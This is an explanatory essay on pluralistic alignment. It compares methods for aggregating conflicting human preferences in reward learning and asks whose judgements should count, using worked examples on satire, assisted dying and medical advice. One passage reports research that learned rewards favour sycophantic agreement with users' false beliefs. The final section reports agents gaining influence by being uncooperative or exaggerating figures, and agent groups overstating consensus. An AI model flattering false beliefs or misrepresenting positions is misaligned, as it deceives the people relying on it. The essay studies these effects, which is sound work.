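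Dierking and colleagues let the developer set a target mix of perspectives. Their training objective maximises reward while keeping the mix close to that target. They prove that the best policy changes how often each perspective appears but weights the responses within each one as ordinary RLHF would. If the target is 60% biting speeches and 40% gentle ones, training can still favour the funniest biting speech. A language model judges which perspective each response expresses. In their experiments, the method raised the reward on one value dimension while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target. The developer has to list the perspectives, set their shares and decide which prompts call for a mix.

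### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy without fitting a score to each response. The developer first trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. Two policies then play a game in which both respond to the same prompt, and each is rewarded by the predicted share of people who would choose its response. The goal is to find the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues first considered this approach, and other researchers then developed versions with a KL penalty.

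An opponent can always copy the policy it faces, so no policy can guarantee itself a win rate above 50%. There is always a policy that guarantees 50%, though it may do so by choosing among responses at random. Voting theorists call the probabilities it assigns to the responses a maximal lottery.

In the assisted-dying cycle, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy that writes each response a third of the time wins exactly half its contests against any opponent. Against an opponent that always writes A, for instance, its win probability is

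⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = ½.

A policy that wrote B half the time and the others a quarter each would win only 46% of its contests against that opponent.

When the groups are unequal, the lottery's probabilities need not match their sizes. In the version of the cycle with groups of 36%, 32% and 32%, the maximal lottery selects A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. C gets more than the 32% who rank it first because each response's share depends on the size of the majority between the other two.

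For the satirical speeches, the maximal lottery always produces the biting speech. It beats each alternative 60 to 40, so a policy that sometimes wrote something else would lose to one that always wrote the biting speech. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats every other by a majority, it is the only solution. The policy has to mix responses only when no such response exists. A cycle among some responses therefore makes no difference if another response beats them all. *Jackpot!* adds that the result holds under some noise, because people who are indifferent can choose at random without changing the solution.

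Nash learning therefore preserves several views only when majorities conflict. Unlike the pooled reward, it favours the speech that most people prefer, but the 40% who rank that speech last now get it every time, as would happen even if the majority were only 51%.

A KL penalty brings back some mixing. If the model chooses only between the two speeches and starts out equally likely to produce either, the odds in favour of A become e^(0.1/τ), where τ is the weight on the penalty and 0.1 is A's margin above 50%. A appears 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.01. As with an ordinary reward, the mix depends heavily on τ, which is unrelated to how many people hold each view.

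Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case distortion for anonymous comparisons, with or without the penalty. They also say that exact duplicates of a response cannot affect a maximal lottery, but near-duplicates can. Nash learning doesn't require the developer to identify groups, but it needs a model that judges pairs of responses, and usually many rounds of training against versions of the policy itself. It sets no limit on what a majority may choose, so protecting people outside the majority requires a separate rule.

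### A separate reward for each group

A developer that knows each annotator's group can fit a separate reward for each group and then decide how to combine them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the policy to raise the score of whichever group is worst off.

In the earlier speech example, the 60% value the biting speech at 10 and the gentle one at 1, and the 40% value them at 0 and 2. If the policy writes the biting speech with probability p and the gentle one otherwise, the first group gets 1 + 9p on average and the second gets 2 − 2p. The lower of these averages is highest when the two are equal, at p = 1/11. The policy then writes the biting speech about 9% of the time, and both groups get about 1.8.

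This result would be the same if the second group made up 4% of the population instead of 40%, because the rule ignores group sizes. That is a reasonable way to protect a small group with a serious need. It also makes the policy depend on which groups the developer recognises, since any one of them can determine it.

The other difficulty is that comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's utilities. Adding 5 to the first group's utilities makes the policy always write the gentle speech, while adding 5 to the second group's makes it write the biting speech 55% of the time. A developer could set the zero point, for instance by giving every group's least favourite response a value of 0, but would then be deciding how badly off each group is.

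Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that methods like this usually need explicit group labels, which developers often don't have.

### Probabilities that match the size of each camp

Kim and colleagues want each response to appear about as often as people rank it first. The ideal policy would pick a person at random and give that person's favourite response, a rule known as random dictatorship. Anonymous comparisons can't reveal what share of people rank each response first, but they do set an upper limit on it. Everyone who ranks response A first chooses it over every rival, so that share can't exceed A's lowest win probability against any rival.

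The method has two steps:

- For each response, find its lowest win probability against any other response.
- Write each response in proportion to that number.

In the speech example, A's lowest win probability is 60%. B's is 40%, against A, and the refusal's is 0%, because everyone prefers B to it. These numbers add up to 100%, so the policy writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, matching the sizes of the two camps.

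This method doesn't always work so well. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers about assisted dying "for", "balanced", "against", and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair then splits evenly, so all three answers get the same reward and the policy produces each one a third of the time. But nobody ranks the balanced answer first, so matching people's first choices would mean producing each of the other two half the time. The comparisons would split the same way if all six possible rankings were equally common, and a third each would then be right.

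Kim and colleagues prove that each camp's favourite gets at least the camp's share divided by the sum of the lowest win probabilities. The sum here is 1.5, so each favourite gets at least two-thirds of its camp's share. A developer can calculate this minimum before using the policy. Kim and colleagues also prove that, with M responses, no method based on win probabilities can guarantee every camp more than 2/M of its share in every population.

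The method also limits what a camp can gain by lying. A camp that makes up a fraction w of the population can't push its favourite's share above (1 + w)/2, however its members misreport. For a camp of 40%, that limit is 70%. In the speech example, lying makes things worse for A's supporters. If they pretend to prefer the refusal to B, as they did to defeat the Borda rule, the refusal's lowest win probability rises to 40% and A's share falls from 60% to 43%.

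No method can both give every group a share and always produce a response that a majority prefers to every other. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that gradually shifts their method from the first goal to the second. They tested the fully proportional version on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The language-model tests used simulated preferences about colours and GPT-4.1's judgements for groups that differed in expertise or preferred style.

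| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio of probability to camp size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Standard RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colours | Direct preference optimisation | 86% | 0.00 |
| Colours | Proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | Direct preference optimisation | 77% | 0.13 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
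| Style | Direct preference optimisation | 85% | 0.38 |
| Style | Proportional | 84% | 0.50 |

The win rate measures how often people prefer the result to a film picked at random, or to the untrained model's answer. On films and colours, making the policy proportional lowered the win rate a lot. This is partly by design, because a policy that serves small camps will often write things most people like less. Even so, the worst-served camp on colours got only 9% of its share. The results for expertise and style differ much less, and Kim and colleagues think errors in GPT-4.1's classifications hide some of the effect. They estimate that the method needs about as much computation as standard RLHF, which needs more than direct preference optimisation.

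The rule counts only first choices, so it gives no weight to a compromise that everyone ranks second. It also sets no minimum standard for responses. If 1% of people most want the model to reveal a doctor's home address, the model will reveal it about 1% of the time. A developer would have to exclude such responses before applying the rule.

### A few rewards that reproduce the splits

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several rewards without asking who the annotators are. They avoid predefined groups because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and small groups may supply too little data. Each reward gets a weight, and the weights add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the rewards that score A higher equals the share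 of people who prefer A.

Two rewards are enough for the speeches, one with weight 0.6 that ranks them A, B, C and one with weight 0.4 that ranks them B, C, A. In general, finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable (assuming P ≠ NP, as is usual), even for one prompt with known win probabilities. An approximately calibrated set can be small, just as a poll can estimate opinion from a small sample. If a developer could copy the preferences of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

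The researchers build the set one reward at a time. They train the first on the observed shares, calculate its errors, train the next on them, and readjust all the weights. They repeated this up to eight times on each of four datasets with several judgements per pair. On prompts kept out of training, two to four rewards together had a lower error than any single reward could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six.

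That comparison favors the method because it counts only which response a reward ranks first. When people split 60/40 on a pair, a single reward then predicts 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward with the right score gap would predict 60%, with no error. The experiment shows that several rewards can represent a split through their rankings, but it doesn't show that they predict splits better than the probabilities from a single reward.

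Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee that the rewards correspond to anyone's views. Return to the population that is evenly divided between "for", "balanced", "against" and the reverse order. These two rewards, with equal weights, are perfectly calibrated to it:

- "balanced", "for", "against"
- "against", "for", "balanced"

The two rewards split evenly on each pair, as the population does, but nobody holds either ranking. If the developer trains one policy on each reward and picks between them at random, users get the balanced answer or the case against assisted dying, but never the case for it, which half the population ranks first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't show which response people would pick from a longer list, and that finding out would take rankings or best-of-several choices.

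They also worry about extreme rewards, and prove that a developer can remove outliers without losing much calibration. An outlier is a reward that disagrees with the population far more than the best possible reward does. The guarantee is useful where people mostly agree. On MultiPref, however, only 63% of annotators on average sided with the majority, so even the best reward would disagree with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. At that level, the theorem rules out almost nothing. A statistical outlier also isn't necessarily an unacceptable view, since a reward could be unusual merely because it scores long answers highly.

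Each extra reward has to be trained, and so does each policy built on it. The developer then has to decide how to use the policies to answer users. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers side by side or merging them into one, choosing the policy that best fits a user's stated preference, or picking a policy at random according to the weights.

### A reward for each person

Some disagreements disappear if each person can have what they want. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equal groups who want summaries of different lengths. One group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The Borda score narrowly favours medium summaries, which everyone values at 1. Giving each group its favourite raises the average value to 3.

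Few users will make enough comparisons to train a reward from scratch. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that share most of the model across users and estimate only a few numbers for each person, such as the weights on a handful of common rewards. These methods can fail for a new user who differs from everyone in the training data.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to avoid retraining altogether. They train a transformer on many people's comparisons. For a new user, they put a few of that user's choices into the model's input, and it predicts the next one. They prove that, in a simplified version, predictions for some users stay wrong however many choices the model is given.

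An example with one feature shows the reason. Suppose two responses always differ by one unit of detail, and a user's utility rises by θ for each unit. The simplified model averages the user's choices, counting +1 for the more detailed response and −1 for the other, and multiplies the result by a fixed number. As the number of choices grows, the average approaches tanh(θ/2), which flattens as θ increases. If the multiplier gives the correct estimate for a user with θ = 1, it gives an estimate of 2.1 for a user with θ = 4. The model then predicts that the second user will choose the more detailed response 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

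An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the same choices would recover θ = 4, so the bias comes from the simplified model. The proof covers a single-layer transformer with a simple form of attention, and larger ones may do better. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that adding response times can remove the bias. They report large improvements on simulated data and on records of human decisions.

A personal reward determines which view a user sees, but it can also reinforce that view. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found that learned rewards often favour agreeing with a user's false belief, and that further training then makes such agreement more common. A reward fitted to someone who likes agreement would favour it even more directly. The paper proposes penalising agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. Developers could apply the same limit to every personal reward,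 whatever the user prefers. Shirali and colleagues suggest that one shared policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Personalisation is also a poor solution when a response affects people other than the user. If a user wants the model to give out a doctor's address, the doctor also has an interest in whether it does.

### A random draw for someone who asks once

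Proportional policies and calibrated sets of rewards can both lead a model to choose its answer at random. Over many requests, this keeps a small majority from supplying every answer, and small shifts in opinion cause only small shifts in what the model writes. One person with one question sees a single draw. These are the chances in the speech example:

| What the model writes | 60% group gets its favourite | 40% group gets its favourite | All users who get their favourite | All users who get their last choice |
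|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always biting | 100% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Always gentle | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Random, 60/40 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 24% |
| User's own choice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The draw gives fewer people their favourite than always writing the biting speech, and more people their last choice than always writing the gentle one. The argument for it therefore has to be that giving everyone a chance is fair, as in Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. That argument is most convincing when people want something they can't share, such as a single donated organ.

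A written answer can usually include more than one view. If a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, a model can give the arguments on both sides. If it instead picked a position at random, it could tell one user that assisted dying should be legal and the next that it should not, for no reason connected to either of them. Neither would know that another answer had been just as likely, and if they relied on the model for advice, they might reasonably feel deceived. Halpern and colleagues themselves say that calibration may not suit highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or sometimes a refusal is often safer. They see random draws as most useful in creative work, such as writing stories, where variety is part of what people want.

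A random draw is also a bad way to tell someone what other people think. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If 80% of its customers want the meat dish, the chain needs to know that figure. A model that recommends the vegan dish to one restaurant in five reproduces the split but doesn't report it.

Sometimes the model can't present both sides, because it has to either do something or decline. Suppose it gives out contested information 40% of the time because 40% of people think it should. A user who keeps asking has a 92% chance of getting the information within five attempts. Answering at random then offers little protection to anyone who might be harmed, and it disadvantages users who accept the first refusal. A consistent rule would treat users more equally, even if many of them disagreed with it.

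A draw is easier to defend if the model says it has picked one of several views and offers to give the others. The user can then treat the answer as a starting point. This only works if the model can still argue well for the other views. One-sided training weakened that ability in Dierking and colleagues' experiments.

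## Who has a claim to be counted, and with what weight

A user writes that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating, and asks why. Response A explains the likely causes, including depression and diabetes, and adds that a brain tumour is possible but rare. Response B tells the user to see a doctor and says little else. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use a request like this to show that annotators can accept the same three principles (be accurate, refer people to experts, reduce anxiety) and still choose different responses, because they rank the principles differently.

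Suppose a developer shows this pair to three panels. Among clinicians, 80% prefer B, because they have seen people misdiagnose themselves. Among patients who have lived with unexplained fatigue, 70% prefer A, because they waited months for an appointment and want to know what to ask. In a public sample, 52.5% prefer B. If the developer combines the clinicians with the patients, B wins whenever clinicians carry more than 40% of the weight. Collecting more comparisons can't settle what the clinicians' share should be, because that depends on why the developer is asking people for their judgements.

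### Five reasons to ask someone

| Reason | Premises | Panel for the fatigue question |
|---|---|---|
| They are affected | A response can change some people's lives. Whoever decides on it should hear from those people. | Patients, and others who bear the consequences |
| They know more | Some responses are better whatever anyone prefers. Some people can tell which more reliably. | Clinicians |
| They use the system | The purpose of the model is to help its users. They know best whether it did. | People who ask it about their health |
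| They belong to a public that should govern it | A model that answers millions of people has effects like those of a shared rule. People who live under shared rules should have an equal say in them. | A public sample, or elected representatives |
| They are accountable for it | Somebody has to answer for any harm. It is unfair to blame people for decisions they couldn't control. | The developer, regulators, or doctors who rely on the model |

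A developer can't easily ask everyone affected, because the group has no clear boundary. Sending every tired person to a doctor affects people who are already waiting for appointments, while not doing so affects people whose illness goes unnoticed. The developer therefore can't list the people affected until it knows what the model will do, which is what the panel is supposed to help decide. Somebody else would also have to speak for those who can't answer, such as the small children and animals that Conitzer and colleagues mention.

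Clinicians know what causes fatigue and how often it is serious, but their training doesn't determine how much worry a patient should accept in exchange for a candid answer. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that when two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can show who was right. No such test exists for most moral disagreements, so a developer can't check who the moral experts are. Peter Singer once argued that moral philosophers have a good claim to be moral experts because they have time to think about moral questions and practice in doing so, but philosophers disagree widely.

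Asking only users leaves out people whom the model harms even though they don't use it, and people who stopped using it because it served them badly. Users' views can differ greatly from the public's. In *Who is the public?*, an account of a workshop on public feedback about AI, Dai (2026) describes poll results one speaker presented. AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

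Giving the whole public an equal say has the opposite fault, because most people have little at stake in any one answer. In the example, most of the people who prefer B have never had unexplained fatigue, and they outvote those who have. It is also unclear which public should govern a model used in dozens of countries.

Whoever is accountable for a response also has an interest in it. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to prefer a response that advises seeing a doctor, even where another would help more, since few people sue over such advice. Accountability is a good reason to let someone make the final decision and require them to explain it, but not to treat their comparisons as better evidence than other people's or to give their interests more weight.

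### Evidence about an answer, or claims to fair treatment

Much of the conflict between these reasons arises because a developer may use comparisons for two different aims. It may want evidence about which response is correct, in which case the weights should follow competence. Or it may see the comparisons as claims by people it owes fair treatment, in which case the weights should follow standing, meaning a person's entitlement to have their view count whether or not they are right. Schuster and Kilov draw a similar line between two reasons to accept a decision you disagree with. You might accept a surgeon's decision because the surgeon probably knows better, and an election result because the procedure was fair, even if you think the voters got it wrong.

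Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for seeking evidence from many people. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each person independently picks the right one with the same probability, above one half. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 people is right 75% of the time, and among 101 people, 98%. A vote among about 40 such people is as accurate as one clinician who is right 90% of the time.

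Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't hold when people share a bias. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but a common misconception lowers that to 20% on the other fifth. Each person is still right 60% of the time on average. A majority of 101 people is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, where it does worse than a person picked at random. The majority is therefore right about 80% of the time overall, and asking a million people wouldn't improve on that.

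Schuster and Kilov think that moral judgements often go wrong in this way. They imagine a society that prizes youth so highly that most people mistakenly approve of endangering the old to protect the young. A model that learned from those people would learn their mistake, and there would be no equivalent of a biopsy to reveal it. Experts can share a bias too. If training led all clinicians to attribute women's fatigue to stress, adding more clinicians to the panel wouldn't help.

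When people differ in competence and their errors are independent, a simple majority is not the best rule. Conitzer and colleagues point to work by Nitzan and Paroush (1982) on weighted majorities. The weights that make the right result most likely, if both answers seem equally probable beforehand, are

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the person's chance of being right. A clinician who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a lay person who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One clinician therefore outvotes five lay people who all disagree, but not six. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts in favour of B.

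That last result makes sense when judgements are treated as evidence, but it would be absurd to apply it to people's claims to fair treatment. A patient who is usually wrong about medicine still has a claim to an answer that takes their fear seriously, and nobody should give that claim negative weight.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, which people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) build on this in *A Matter of Principle?*, arguing that models should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process. They argue that telling a model to follow people's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. It also offers the wrong kind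 of justification, because it ignores the need to justify the model's behaviour to the people the model influences. On this view, someone waiting for a doctor's appointment has a claim in the fatigue case even if they never use the model.

People can all have a claim to be counted without having equal weight. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, holds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose patients with unexplained fatigue make up 10% of the public and, as before, 70% of them prefer A, compared with 45% of everyone else. With equal weights, B wins by 52.5% to 47.5%. A wins if each patient's claim counts more than 2.25 times as much as a non-patient's.

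Comparisons can't supply that multiplier, for the same reason that they couldn't show how much the Pell Grant mattered to low-income students. Somebody has to argue for it, and every group has a reason to argue for a large one. One way to restrain them is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be healthy but anxious, seriously ill, or waiting to see a doctor can't favour one of the three out of self-interest. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes Gabriel's proposal to choose principles for AI in this way. People can also understand and debate a principle more easily than a dataset of individual choices.

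A developer could also serve the two aims in separate steps. It could ask clinicians which responses are medically sound, discard the rest, and let patients and the public compare what remains. Clinicians would then have great influence on questions of fact but no special influence on how much worry is acceptable. I expect most of the arguments would be about which questions clinicians should settle. For example, "This answer will frighten people needlessly" is partly a prediction, on which clinicians have evidence, and partly a judgement about what counts as needless.

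### One person, one vote

Ordinary fitting weights every comparison equally, so annotators who submit more comparisons have more influence on the reward. This is hard to defend as fair, because having more free time doesn't give someone a stronger claim to be counted. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of an AI assistant that learns from past reviews for a scientific conference. Senior researchers and native English speakers tend to write the most reviews, so the assistant learns their style. Junior reviewers find it less useful, so they use it less and supply less data, which makes it even less useful to them.

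If comparisons are evidence, extra ones from the same person do add information, but seldom in proportion. Take a general question, such as how much better a response becomes when it names rare causes. A person's average answer contains two errors. One is noise, which shrinks as they judge more pairs, and the other is a personal leaning, which doesn't. The best weight for someone who has judged m pairs is proportional to

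1 / (b² + s²/m),

where b is the typical size of people's leanings and s is the noise in one judgement. If b and s are equal, 100 comparisons from one person deserve only about twice the weight of a single comparison. They deserve 100 times the weight only if nobody has a leaning, which is the assumption behind treating all disagreement as error.

Both aims are therefore better served by something closer to one person, one vote, though this makes the fit noisier. The developer then has to know which accounts belong to separate people, because, as Conitzer and colleagues note, someone may take part in an online vote under several accounts. Counting people equally stops a campaigner from gaining weight by submitting more comparisons, but not by opening more accounts. Identity checks would make that harder, though they might also discourage people from giving honest views about depression or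 other private matters.

### Finding a public

A developer that wants the public's views still has to find people who can supply them. Dai considers three candidates:

- Users leave records of real conversations. The records show what people do in practice, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards.
- Study participants and poll respondents answer the questions a researcher wants to ask. But academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and the people at the workshop were unsure how this affects who takes part. Dai advises against reading more than one significant figure into a poll. By that standard the 52.5% majority for B becomes 50%, and decides nothing.
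- Anyone can report a problem on their own initiative. Volunteers may raise matters that no researcher thought of, but they are likely to be people with spare time or a grievance.

Conitzer and colleagues start with the people a system will affect and consider how to choose a smaller group from among them. A developer could draw a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect an assembly that represents their views proportionally. Each stakeholder could also delegate their say to someone else, who could pass it on again.

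Delegation suits the medical case well, because a patient could keep the vote and leave the judgement to a doctor of their choice. Standing would determine how many votes there are, and each person would decide whose competence to rely on. The risk is that thousands of people choose the same doctor, whose single opinion would then have enormous weight on the panel. The jury theorem would give no reason to trust that opinion.

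A good panel isn't enough to make the result legitimate, in the sense that people who disagree with it have good reason to accept it. Schuster and Kilov argue that RLHF would lack this legitimacy even if everyone affected took part. They contrast it with a referendum on whether past substance abuse should affect someone's place on the waiting list for an organ. Voters can debate the proposal beforehand, and they know what a yes vote means. People who judge individual transplant cases to train a model don't know what policy it will learn from their answers, and can't find out afterwards how their answers affected it.

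This is a high standard, since even voters can't foresee how officials will apply a law in every case. But voters can at least read the law. Written principles for AI models come closer to meeting the objection than comparisons do, as long as somebody applies them as people expected.

### The people who apply the rules

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a general principle rarely determines what to do in a particular case, so somebody has to interpret it. Buyl and colleagues call the interpreter's latitude "alignment discretion" and tried to measure it. They had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, or whether neither did. The response pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from PKU-SafeRLHF.

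The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, either no principle favoured one response, or all those that did favoured the same one. Even when the principles agreed, human annotators had chosen the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the annotators were not defying these 21, and GPT-4o's interpretation of them is only one of those possible. The rates are also no higher than ordinary disagreement might produce, since OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

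The results on conflicting principles are more troubling. Buyl and colleagues estimated annotators' priorities by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to contests between principles instead of responses. In Anthropic's data, annotators tended to favour rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism, and gave low priority to protecting free speech. Nobody had voted on that order, but two reward models that the researchers trained on the data largely reproduced it, ordering only 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators.

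The language models that the researchers then trained with those rewards did not reliably learn the order, and differed from the annotators on 71% and 44% of pairs. These models were small, had differed almost as much before training, and were tested only on judging responses, not on writing them. Still, the result suggests that a developer can learn a panel's priorities accurately and then fail to pass them on to a model.

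Adding principles wouldn't remove annotators' discretion, because fewer pairs would be left uncovered but the principles would probably conflict more often. Buyl and colleagues compare this discretion to that of judges. Courts develop precedents slowly, case by case, which leaves time for review and correction. An annotator usually records a choice without a reason, and a model can then repeat it in millions of conversations.

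The developer has more discretion than any annotator. When OpenAI collected public views on its rules, it started from the premise that no one person or institution should decide how AI ought to behave for everyone, but its own staff had the final say. A panel that the company can overrule only advises it, and a developer that cites public input should say whether that input was advisory or binding.

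Rules about whose claims count for how much don't solve this problem, because someone has to choose those rules too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* suggests that the best answer will probably draw on principles that emerge from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. Schuster and Kilov doubt that broad participation is practical, since it could be slow, expensive and a burden on citizens. They would rather make AI systems accountable the way unelected officials are. People can accept a health official's restrictions on smoking, even if they disagree, because elected bodies oversee the official and the official gives reasons that anyone can contest.

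In the fatigue case, a health regulator could review the developer's rule on when the model should send people to a doctor. The developer would publish its reasons, and a patient harmed by the rule could ask for a review. I find this the most practical of the proposals because it allows correction when the original panel was wrong or badly chosen. But it depends on the published reasons being the real ones, and Schuster and Kilov warn that a model's justification for an answer may not match the process that produced it.

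### Agents that speak for people

A panel can consider only as many decisions as its members have time for. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, had an agent interview each person about a topic in AI safety and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate agent drafted the group's policy for dividing a budget among four priorities and revised it during the discussion.

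To learn what gives an agent influence, the researchers first ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They scored how closely the final budget matched the one each person wanted by adding up the differences for each priority, halving the total and subtracting it from 100. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the match is 80.

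Agents achieved closer matches when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state the person's preferred figures. Exaggerating the figures also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those based on Claude Opus 5, while those based on Mistral Large had less. Instructions to be more or less analytical made no significant difference.

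Giving everyone one agent therefore doesn't give everyone equal influence. Some of the inequality might be acceptable if the aim is to gather evidence, since a long message can contain more evidence than a short one. But an agent adds no evidence by being stubborn or speaking late. If people brought their own agents, those who could afford a more persuasive model might also have more influence.

In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States each tried three processes in random order. In one, they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents. In another, an agent represented them, and in the third, they gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy. On a 10-point scale, their average satisfaction was 7.6 with taking part directly, 6.9 with the agent and 6.1 with the single model. They rated the agent's process about as fair as direct discussion, with no significant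 difference.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. That figure matches the results of the questionnaire participants completed after each process. Agents closed a little over half the gap on the 10-point scale and about 40% on the ratings participants gave during the processes.

Participants whose agents were less cooperative leaned more towards being represented than the average participant. These agents also had more influence in the simulations, so people have two reasons to ask for an uncooperative agent, but if everybody does, nobody gains an advantage. Four-fifths of participants were moderately or extremely worried that the process could be manipulated. The other agents in each discussion played invented people, so the experiment couldn't show how people react when a real opponent's agent defeats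 their own.

Agents may also agree too readily. When Anthis and colleagues had agents for simulated people write policies in words, with no budget to divide, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task (2026)* compares groups of people with groups of language models on the same problem. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for ordinary chat models. If agents for clinicians and patients quickly settled on telling the tired user to see a doctor, a developer couldn't assume that the patients would have agreed, and would have to show them the result and ask.
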